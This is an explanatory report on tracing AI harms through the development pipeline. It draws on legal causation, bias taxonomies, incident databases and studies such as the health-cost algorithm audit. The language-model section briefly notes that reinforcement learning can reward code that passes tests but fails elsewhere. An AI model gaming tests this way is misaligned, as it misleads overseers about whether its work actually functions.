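# Tracing AI harms to stages, tasks and actors in the development pipeline

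## Stages, tasks and actors, and what it means to trace a harm

Tracing an AI harm means identifying which steps in making and using an AI system contributed to an injury, loss or unfair decision, and which people and organisations were behind those steps. Engineers do this when they debug a faulty model, accident investigators when they reconstruct a crash, and courts when they decide who must pay. They use different evidence and do not always mean the same thing by "cause".

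An AI system's pipeline is the sequence of work that produces it. Its stages are purpose setting, data preparation, model design and training, evaluation, deployment and operation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides the pipeline differently, starting earlier with the question of whether AI suits the job at all. A task is a piece of work within a stage, such as choosing the quantity a model predicts. An actor is a person, team or organisation that carries out or controls a task. A trace is an account, backed by evidence, that links a harm to the tasks that contributed to it and to the actors who performed them.

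### A hiring screen, stage by stage

A company that wants software to rank applicants for sales jobs needs a predictive model, a program that uses statistical patterns in past cases to estimate an outcome for new ones. Somebody first has to decide which outcome to predict. The company may want personable salespeople, but that quality is hard to measure. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how an employer in this position might settle for sales figures, which are easier to monitor. Sales then serve as a proxy label, a measurable quantity that the model learns to predict instead of the quality the employer cares about. This choice can do harm even if the code has no errors. If the firm used to give its best territories to men, women's past sales will understate their ability, and the model will repeat that gap in its predictions.

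Data engineers then collect records of past employees, clean them and attach a sales figure to each. Data scientists choose which details of a résumé the model may use and run a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the records. Evaluators test the model on records they held back from training. Passi and Barocas point out that if these records carry the same faulty labels as the training records, the model scores well and the mistakes go unnoticed. At deployment, software engineers connect the model to the applicant database and a personnel manager sets the minimum score for an interview. In operation, recruiters act on the rankings and, ideally, somebody monitors whom they turn away.

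An applicant may encounter other models besides the screening model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial tools for writing job descriptions, finding candidates, reading résumés, analysing video interviews and predicting who will stay.

Real projects are also less orderly than this walk-through. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a project at a US e-commerce company where one of its two authors worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The project manager asked for better "quality" leads. Business staff took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the customer, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for about a tenth of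 the leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a customer's chances, so the target became whether the score exceeded 500. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the project ended two months later. The data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the problem itself, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset records. The final target resulted from decisions by several people, none of whom set out to choose it.

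### A language model, stage by stage

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers usually keep their pipelines as trade secrets, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Two shorter phases follow, one on selected material such as mathematics and code problems and one on long documents. The three phases took about 47 days for the larger model, on up to 1,024 processors.

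Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as using the same next-token method on pairs of prompts and good responses. Preference tuning then shows the model pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from a second model that imitates human judgement or from a fixed rule. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, check mathematical answers against known solutions and run the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test. Writing those tests is a task that can matter later, because the training also rewards a program that passes the tests but fails elsewhere.

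After training, the system prompt and the software around the model further shape how the system behaves. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that may give the model a role, forbid certain behaviour or fix the format of its answers. Ordinary software around the model fetches documents, connects tools and filters inputs and outputs. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a résumé screener built this way. The hiring organisation supplies the job requirements, the screening rules and the permissions, which determine who may change a rule or authorise an exception. The language model interprets each résumé against the requirements and rules, and the system stores its assessment for later review. An unfair rejection could therefore start in the pretraining text, a fine-tuning example, a sentence of the system prompt or a screening rule, and different companies may control each of these.

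### Who does the work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk. An appendix to the framework, *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, groups people by the work they do. The groups fit the six stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | NIST category | Typical tasks | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose setting, data preparation | AI design | Stating objectives and assumptions; gathering, cleaning and documenting data | Data scientists, domain experts, product managers, funders, data providers |
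| Model design and training | AI development | Selecting, calibrating and training models | Machine learning experts, developers |
| Evaluation | Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Checking assumptions, validating the model, tracking incidents | Evaluators and auditors |
| Deployment | AI deployment | Piloting, checking fit with older systems, ensuring legal compliance | System integrators, software developers, end users |
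| Operation | Operation and monitoring | Running the system, assessing its output and impacts | Operators, compliance experts, managers |

In NIST's scheme, evaluation happens throughout the pipeline, and NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends that the people who verify a model be different from those who build and use it. Other categories of actor also span the stages. Procurement staff buy systems, and senior managers and boards govern them. Third parties supply data, models or whole systems. Affected individuals, such as job applicants, may never use the software. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so the list of design actors, which includes experts in that field, may change.

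When an employer buys a hiring screen, the vendor is the provider and does most of the design and development, while the employer is the deployer. Language models involve more parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the provider of the underlying model, the party that fine-tunes it, the application developer, the deploying organisation and the professional who relies on the output. Each holds different records. For example, the model provider has evaluation reports, the party that fine-tunes the model has fine-tuning records, and the application developer has application logs. Staff turnover scatters the evidence further. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in different roles join and leave a project at different stages, and that any one of them is unlikely to know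 enough about the whole.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks who is responsible for a harm may want to know which step made a difference to it, who performed or controlled that step, or who should answer for the result. This three-way split draws on *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

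Suppose a vendor's hiring screen rejects good applicants who took time off to raise children. The problem disappears when the screen is retrained without a data filter that had deleted every employee record with a gap of more than a year, so the harm can be traced to that filter. A junior engineer wrote the filter to a specification that a product manager controlled, but neither of them necessarily has to pay for the harm. The vendor may be liable as their employer, under the rule of vicarious liability, and the company that bought the screen may have neglected a check of its own.

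In practice, people often treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but note that the engineering failures were well documented and that prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

Sources disagree somewhat about how tightly the questions connect. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary for legal liability, but never sufficient. *What's my role?* (2024) allows that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence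 without personally causing the harm, but only if the employee caused it.

### Kinds of cause

It is easy to make mistakes when identifying which stage may have caused a harm. Black and colleagues gave 37 students a 45-minute lecture on how choices along the pipeline lead to harm, then asked them to explain a harm in a field of their choice. All the students had already taken at least one machine learning course, but many answered "biased data" or something equally broad. One group attributed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities to the tool's recording only three racial categories, although no plausible mechanism connects the two.

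A firmer approach is to estimate a step's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that step had been absent or different. This requires stating the alternative. For example, a model has to predict something, so the effect of choosing sales figures as the label is defined only relative to another label.

This idea is closely related to the but-for test in law, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the victim would not have suffered it without that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American law. The test fails when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. Suppose a screening model shortlists men 12 percentage points more often than women. Engineers remove a suspect data filter and retrain the model, but the gap stays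 at 12 points. They restore the filter and change the label instead, and the gap is still 12. When they change both, it falls to 2. Each step has a counterfactual effect of zero on its own, but together they account for 10 points of the gap. This is an interaction, because the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects. An investigator who tested one step at a time would have wrongly ruled out both.

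When each of two culpable acts was sufficient by itself to cause the harm, courts hold both actors liable. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that gives the same result, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Even without the label, the filter and the rest of the pipeline were enough to produce the gap. If the filter is also removed, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the filter counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the label a cause too.

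A contributing cause has to meet a lower standard. International civil aviation rules define a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe (quoted by the pilots' federation IFALPA in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations*, 2023). Investigators don't have to prove that the accident would not have happened without that factor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) used the term similarly when it examined two fatal crashes in which Ford cars under hands-free automation failed to stop for stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes.

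The aviation definition also covers omissions, and in AI development the omission is often a check that nobody ran. The missing check made a difference only if it would have revealed the fault and someone would have acted on the finding. Countless people failed to run the check, and only a duty or an assigned role distinguishes the evaluator from everyone else, so we have to establish whose job it was before we can ask whether the omission caused the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law likewise usually doesn't hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, with exceptions for those who have a special status, undertook the task or created the danger. Even when two actors both had a duty, courts mostly hold neither liable if either omission alone would have been enough for the harm to occur. A vendor and an employer who each skipped a necessary test could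 therefore both escape liability.

### Repair and redress

An engineer who wants to stop a harm from recurring needs to know which change would stop it, and can often work on the current version of the system without identifying who was responsible. The best repair may be at a different stage from the one where the fault entered. For example, a firm that cannot relabel its old data might add a human review. A rejected applicant who sues for negligence has to establish much more: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. The applicant has to establish this for the system as it was on the day of the decision.

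Some institutions keep the two purposes apart by law. The NTSB investigates to improve safety and does not assign fault, and a US statute bars any use of its reports in civil suits for damages over the accidents they describe. IFALPA would go further and drop the word "causes" from accident reports, because readers take it to mean blame. The separation helps investigators find out what happened, but an injured person cannot simply use their findings in court.

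### Stages that repeat and systems that change

Two conditions make it much harder to trace a harm back through the pipeline than the description so far suggests. The first is that stages repeat. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings and carried the best result forward. After the first release, they continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce a new version. When developers use the results of one round to decide what to do in the next, an early fault can alter later choices and no longer have a single place of origin.

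The other condition is that systems change during public use. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that providers update a language model's weights (its internal numbers), safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers alter the document collections and prompts around it. The system an inspector examined may therefore not be the one running a week later. Such a change affected a discrimination inquiry into the US lender Upstart. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then tested many combinations of input data to find a model with less disparity and similar accuracy. Relman Colfax reported in September 2022 that it had identified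 what was likely a viable alternative, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The firm could only recommend that Upstart apply the same methods to the new model and to later ones.

Upstart's update was an ordinary revision of a finished product. A field test, by contrast, is a trial of an unfinished or changed system on real people, roads or networks. Developers expect to change the system in response to what happens during the test, so the version involved in a harm may be gone within days unless somebody has saved it.

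## Sorting harms by the stage where they enter

An investigator who cannot re-run the system that caused the harm, or has not yet tried, can still make an informed guess about where the fault entered. Researchers have listed typical faults for this purpose and matched each one to a stage of the pipeline. Developers can use such a list to check a model they are still building for faults. Others have applied similar lists to hundreds of incidents that they know only from news reports.

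### Six sources of harm, and later a seventh

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argued that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone choose a remedy. They named six narrower sources of harm, roughly in the order they arise in the pipeline.

Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. It arises when even accurate data would lead a model to do something harmful. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate but might still reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether the accurate result is a fault can't be settled by measurement, and Suresh and Guttag leave that judgement to stakeholders, including the people the results affect.

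Representation bias enters when developers choose a population and sample from it. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on ImageNet do worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even perfect random sampling can produce representation bias, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only about 5% of the examples.

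Measurement bias, which includes bad proxy labels, enters when developers choose what to record and what to predict. Developers often use arrests as a proxy for crime, as in COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and Suresh and Guttag attribute this partly to the mismeasured data. Enough data would average out random recording errors, but not errors that differ between groups.

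Aggregation bias enters during model construction, when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same data mean different things. Doctors use HbA1c, a blood measure, to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. A single model that predicts complications may therefore not work well for any group, even if the training data include the same number of patients from each group.

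Evaluation bias enters when the test data do not resemble the people the model will be used on, or when the chosen measure of success hides failures. Commercial face-analysis programs performed much worse on dark-skinned women, who appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one common test set and 4.4% in another. A program could fail on most of those images and lose only a few percentage points of overall accuracy. Suresh and Guttag think unrepresentative training data probably caused the weakness, which the test sets then failed to expose.

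Deployment bias arises after release, when people use a model for a problem it was not built to solve. For instance, judges may use a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence. The bias can also arise when developers test a model as if it acted alone, even though a judge will interpret its score before making a decision.

Suresh and Guttag added a seventh source, learning bias, in the 2021 version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. It arises when a choice about how to train the model widens gaps in performance between groups. One example is differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. Such training also reduces the influence of under-represented groups, so the model performs worse on them. Shrinking a model to save memory can have a similar effect,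 because the smaller model keeps what it learned about common cases but loses what it learned about rare ones.

The seven sources only loosely match the stages in other frameworks in the field. Suresh and Guttag's pipeline begins with data collection and has no separate stage for setting a purpose, so they treat the choice of what to predict as a data problem. Passi and Barocas treat the same choice as part of formulating the problem. Two investigators using different frameworks could therefore agree on what went wrong with a hiring screen but attribute it to different stages.

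### Why more data repaired one model and not the other

Suresh and Guttag use an invented example to show why these distinctions matter in practice. An engineer builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects images of women until the two sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves on women. A colleague is building a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings of earlier candidates. His model rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

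Writing the pipeline as a series of functions makes the difference clearer. Let *X* be the true characteristics of the people in a population and *Y* the true outcome of interest. A sampling function *s* selects some of those people for the dataset. Two functions, *r* and *t*, turn their true characteristics and outcomes into the recorded versions, *X′* and *Y′*. Training finds a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*. An evaluation function *k* scores the predictions, and a function *h* turns a prediction and other information into a decision.

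The smile detector's problem came from *s*. The dataset contained too few women, but its labels correctly recorded who was smiling, so extra images of women supplied the missing data. The hiring model's problem came from *t*, which replaced a candidate's real qualifications with somebody's opinion of them. Adding candidates did not fix this, because each one passed through the same *t*.

If the raters score women one point lower out of ten than equally qualified men, then *Y′* for women equals *Y* − 1, plus some random error. Increasing the number of women rated from 50 to 5,000 turns the model's rough estimate of this penalty into an almost exact one, so the model reproduces the raters' prejudice more accurately. To remove this bias, the engineer has to change *t*, perhaps by recording how people performed on standard work tasks.

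The two versions of the framework differ on how to counter historical bias. In 2019, Suresh and Guttag grouped it with measurement bias and expected that changing the sample would not help with either. In the later version, they locate historical bias in the true distribution of *X* and *Y* and suggest that developers might counter it by oversampling some groups.

### Labelling incidents from the outside

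Unlike Suresh and Guttag's engineers, people who study public incidents usually cannot inspect the system's data. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, compiled by its editors mainly from news reports and other public documents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed a method for inferring technical causes from such reports. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies incidents by the system's goal (such as translation), the technology behind it (such as a particular type of neural network) and the technical cause of the failure. One possible cause is concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

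An annotator starts with the system's goal, which news reports almost always reveal, and then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The labels on those incidents, together with expert knowledge of how engineers usually build such systems, suggest which technology was probably involved. The goal and the technology then narrow down the likely causes of failure. The annotator links each label to a passage in a report and marks it "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does.

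Pittaras and McGregor's first batch covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Each incident received an average of 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for causes of failure. About 51% of the labels were marked "potential" rather than "known". Pittaras and McGregor's description of the reports implies that nearly all the goal labels were "known". If so, roughly three-fifths of the technology and cause labels were "potential".

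*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of more than 750 incidents. On the database's *GMF* page in July 2026, the most common "known" cause was generalisation failure, with 68 incidents. In these cases, a system performed badly on inputs unlike those in its training data. The most common "potential" cause was a limited dataset, with 26 incidents, and incomplete recording of relevant attributes had 20. Neither of these data faults was among the five most common "known" causes. An outsider can often see that a system failed on an unfamiliar case, but has to guess whether a limited dataset was the reason.

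The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified each by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome was expected) and timing (whether the risk occurs before or after deployment). A system counts as deployed once end users, and not only its developers, are using it. The taxonomy was designed to classify risks, but researchers have since used language models to apply it to actual incidents. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed the following labels for 988 incidents.

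| Question | Labels and number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699 (71%), human 281 (28%), other 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional 560 (57%), intentional 416 (42%), other 12 (1%) |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958 (97%), pre-deployment 22 (2%), other 8 (1%) |

MIT researchers run a separate tracker that classifies every incident in the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* charts the results and shows that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year were classified as pre-deployment.

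The 97% figure mostly reflects how the database collects its cases, so it doesn't show that 97% of faults enter after release. The timing label refers to when the risk "is presented as occurring". For example, a hiring screen with a bad proxy label rejects its first applicant after deployment, although somebody chose the label months earlier. An incident also has to harm someone, or nearly harm someone, to enter the database, and that seldom happens before people start using a system.

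The entity label has a similar weakness. The taxonomy gives the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause and the AI system's own decisions as an AI cause, so the hiring screen fits both. The share of incidents under each label also depends on the kinds of incident people report. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The proportions labelled human and intentional rose over the same years. Those proportions could keep rising even if developers didn't change how they build their systems.

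### How far annotators agree

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether language models can replace human annotators. Two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents. The reviewers' independent ratings of harm severity had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other.

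This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The reviewers wrote the consensus themselves, so each probably agreed with it more often than with the other reviewer. The researchers also measured raw agreement on the causal taxonomy without correcting for chance, and chance agreement is high when one answer dominates. Two readers who assigned timing labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 94% of the time. Because the reviewers were told to use only the reports, their agreement shows that they read the press coverage the same way, but not that they identified the right cause.

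Paeth and colleagues describe another of the database's taxonomies, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed to classify types of harm. Its developers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures. These revisions reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people brought different personal and cultural experiences to the task.

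### From a label to a cause

A stage label is a hypothesis about the cause of a harm, and someone still has to test it. The 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's framework replaces the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records. The model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and the researcher suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks. Her suspicion has no real support until she adds more of these women's records, retrains the model and finds that it improves.

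Her original finding has another possible explanation within the same framework. Doctors may have failed to diagnose some women's heart attacks, in which case the records label those women as healthy. Suresh and Guttag classify this kind of underdiagnosis as measurement bias. Too few examples and wrong labels could each cause a model to miss women's heart attacks, and both problems could be present at once. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by changing one step and rerunning the pipeline, but not by reading about the model's errors.

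The categories overlap because faults combine. Suresh and Guttag use risk assessment in criminal justice to illustrate both measurement bias and deployment bias, and they say that their categories are not mutually exclusive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether incident categories could be made exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. For now, an annotator who must choose one category decides which of several contributing faults to count, and any statistics depend on those decisions.

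Outsiders also lack the necessary evidence. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that they seldom know the exact causes of an incident, so their method draws on the labels of similar incidents. But if early annotators wrongly guess that most translation failures come from limited datasets, later annotators will see that pattern and may repeat the guess. The labels could then look increasingly consistent without any new evidence. The "potential" mark and the written explanations at least allow a later editor to find and correct such guesses.

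More disclosure would help, but it would not solve the problem entirely. Paeth and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Even developers may have incomplete logs, and customers may have altered the system or connected it to other systems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty components had entered the decision process. Investigators can sometimes answer such questions from internal records, but a database of news reports cannot supply those records. Given this limitation, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents from the database, instead uses the reports to examine how developers, deployers and lawmakers responded to harm.

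### Harms that fit few stages or none

Some harms involve no technical fault. A program that produces a convincing fake video of a politician has worked as intended, and the harm comes from the person who used it. Paeth and colleagues say that the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy need not cover such cases. They also have trouble with harms to society as a whole. In one incident, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election result. It is hard to say which individuals this harmed, let alone which development task was at fault.

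CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how MIT researchers and CSET used language models to classify more than 1,000 AI law and policy documents by the risks they mention and which of six stages they cover, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, and less often with collecting and processing data. The documents mention security weaknesses, privacy breaches and unreliable performance at all six stages. They give little coverage to societal risks and risks specific to the most advanced AI systems, or mention them at only a few stages.

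These findings describe what lawmakers and other authors wrote, so a risk they never mention in connection with data collection may still originate there. The evidence is also preliminary. Most of the documents come from the United States, and the pilot compared the language models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the models misapplied one category, "governance failure", so badly that the results for that category are unusable.

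### Choosing a repair

Stage labels are easier to defend as a guide to repairs than as proof of a cause. Suresh and Guttag link each source of harm to the part of the pipeline that engineers would have to change. For representation bias, engineers can change the sample. For measurement bias, they need better labels or better ways to record features. A model that treats different groups alike may need a structure that allows for their differences. For learning bias, engineers need a different training objective or method. Evaluators can report results separately for each group or build more representative test sets, as some developers of face-analysis software did after the study of dark-skinned women. Deployment bias may require a display that shows users how uncertain a prediction is. Suresh and Guttag did not turn these suggestions into a checklist because they did not want to imply that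 a general set of solutions exists.

A label can be useful in this way without identifying the cause precisely. If the engineer with the hiring model had suspected measurement bias, he could have examined how people produced the ratings before collecting more data. A repair can work even when the label is only partly right. Learning bias worsens a model's performance on under-represented groups, so adding examples from those groups may reduce the harm even if the training objective also contributes to it.

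This defence applies only to stage labels that separate faults with different repairs. "Post-deployment" is too broad, since it covers deliberate fraud, careless use and a proxy label that someone chose long before release. More specific stage labels can mislead too. In the earlier hiring screen example, a data filter and a training label were each enough to produce the gap between men and women. If a team correctly suspected the training label and changed it, the filter would still produce the gap, and the team might then drop the correct hypothesis.

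Labels can also help a team decide whom to ask, and when. Piorkowski and colleagues recommend linking every risk to the stage at which someone can identify it, so that the people who know a component best assess it while that knowledge is still available. This is harder for a company that licenses a language model, because the provider often does not share details of how it built and tested the model. The incident database's Risk Checklists feature offers some help. A team planning a new system can enter the system's goal and technology and retrieve past incidents in which similar systems failed.

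## Changing one step and running the pipeline again

The most direct way to test whether a step caused a harm is to change that step, keep the rest of the pipeline the same, retrain the model and measure the harm again. The difference between the two measurements estimates the step's counterfactual effect. Data from the original system alone are seldom enough to estimate this effect. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, explain that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

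### Predicting illness instead of cost

Many US health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs, and they use commercial software to find those patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

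Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

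The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a proxy label for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

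To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
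| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share by 12.6 percentage points. The new cost model is the right baseline for this comparison because the commercial product was trained on national data. Comparing the product with the new chronic-conditions model would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the training data.

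The manufacturer later repeated the analysis of its product on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, but kept the product's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

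The researchers also examined what doctors did with the scores. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Better use of the scores at deployment could therefore have achieved much of what a new label would have.

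Predicting cost produced this gap only because spending differed between equally ill Black and white patients. The manufacturer controlled the label but not the spending. Its choice of label was not unusual, since the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

### Varying nine decisions at once

Obermeyer and colleagues suspected a particular step. Developers who don't suspect one can use multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) adapted it to the fairness of predictive models. They used US census survey data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance, and they varied nine decisions.

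| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Sensitive inputs to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups to drop from the training data | Five options, from none to all but the two largest |
| Rescaling of numerical inputs | No or yes |
| Grouping of ages | None, or one of three sets of bands |
| Grouping of incomes | None, or one of three sets of bands |
| Coding of ordered categories | A separate column for each category, or a single number |
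| Type of model | Four common types |
| Split between training and test data | Random, or balanced by insurance status, race, or both |
| Cutoff for turning a score into a yes or no | A fixed score of 0.5, or a cutoff at the lowest 10% or 25% of scores |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 combinations. Simson and colleagues trained a model for each one and measured its fairness with the equalized odds difference. This measure compares how often the model correctly predicts that insured people have insurance, and how often it wrongly predicts that uninsured people do, across racial groups. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate. A score of 0 means the groups have identical rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

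The 61,440 fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. A model's accuracy correlated only weakly with its fairness score (0.19), and many models that performed about equally well overall had very different fairness scores.

Some of this range probably comes from the measure. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If the test set includes only one or two members of a group, a single prediction can move that group's rate from 0% to 50% or 100%. A score of 0 is not necessarily good, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also scores 0.

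### Splitting the variation into shares

A list of 61,440 scores does not show which decisions mattered. Simson and colleagues therefore divided the variance of the scores, a standard measure of how widely they spread, among the decisions. van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, set out the method, known as functional analysis of variance:

*V* = Σ *V*<sub>*U*</sub>, summed over every non-empty subset *U* of the decisions

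Here *V* is the total variance, and *V*<sub>*U*</sub> is the part due to the decisions in *U* jointly, after removing the parts due to any smaller group of them. The share of *U* is *V*<sub>*U*</sub> / *V*, and the shares add up to 1.

For a single decision such as the cutoff, the analyst averages the scores for each option over all settings of the other decisions, then subtracts the overall average. The mean of the squares of these differences is the cutoff's *V*<sub>*U*</sub>. For a pair of decisions, the analyst averages the scores for each combination of their options, then subtracts the overall average and both single-decision effects. The remainder is the interaction between the two decisions, and its mean square is the pair's *V*<sub>*U*</sub>. Larger groups work the same way.

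Nine decisions have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 shares, one for each decision and each combination of decisions. The method of splitting people between training and test data had the largest share, 37.5%. The interaction between the split and the cutoff accounted for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. The other 508 shares were at most 0.8% each and totaled about 23%.

The interaction was large because the effect of the cutoff reversed. The 10% cutoff gave the fairest models on average under every way of splitting the data except the one that balanced insurance status, where it gave the least fair. An engineer who compared cutoffs under only one kind of split could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other splits.

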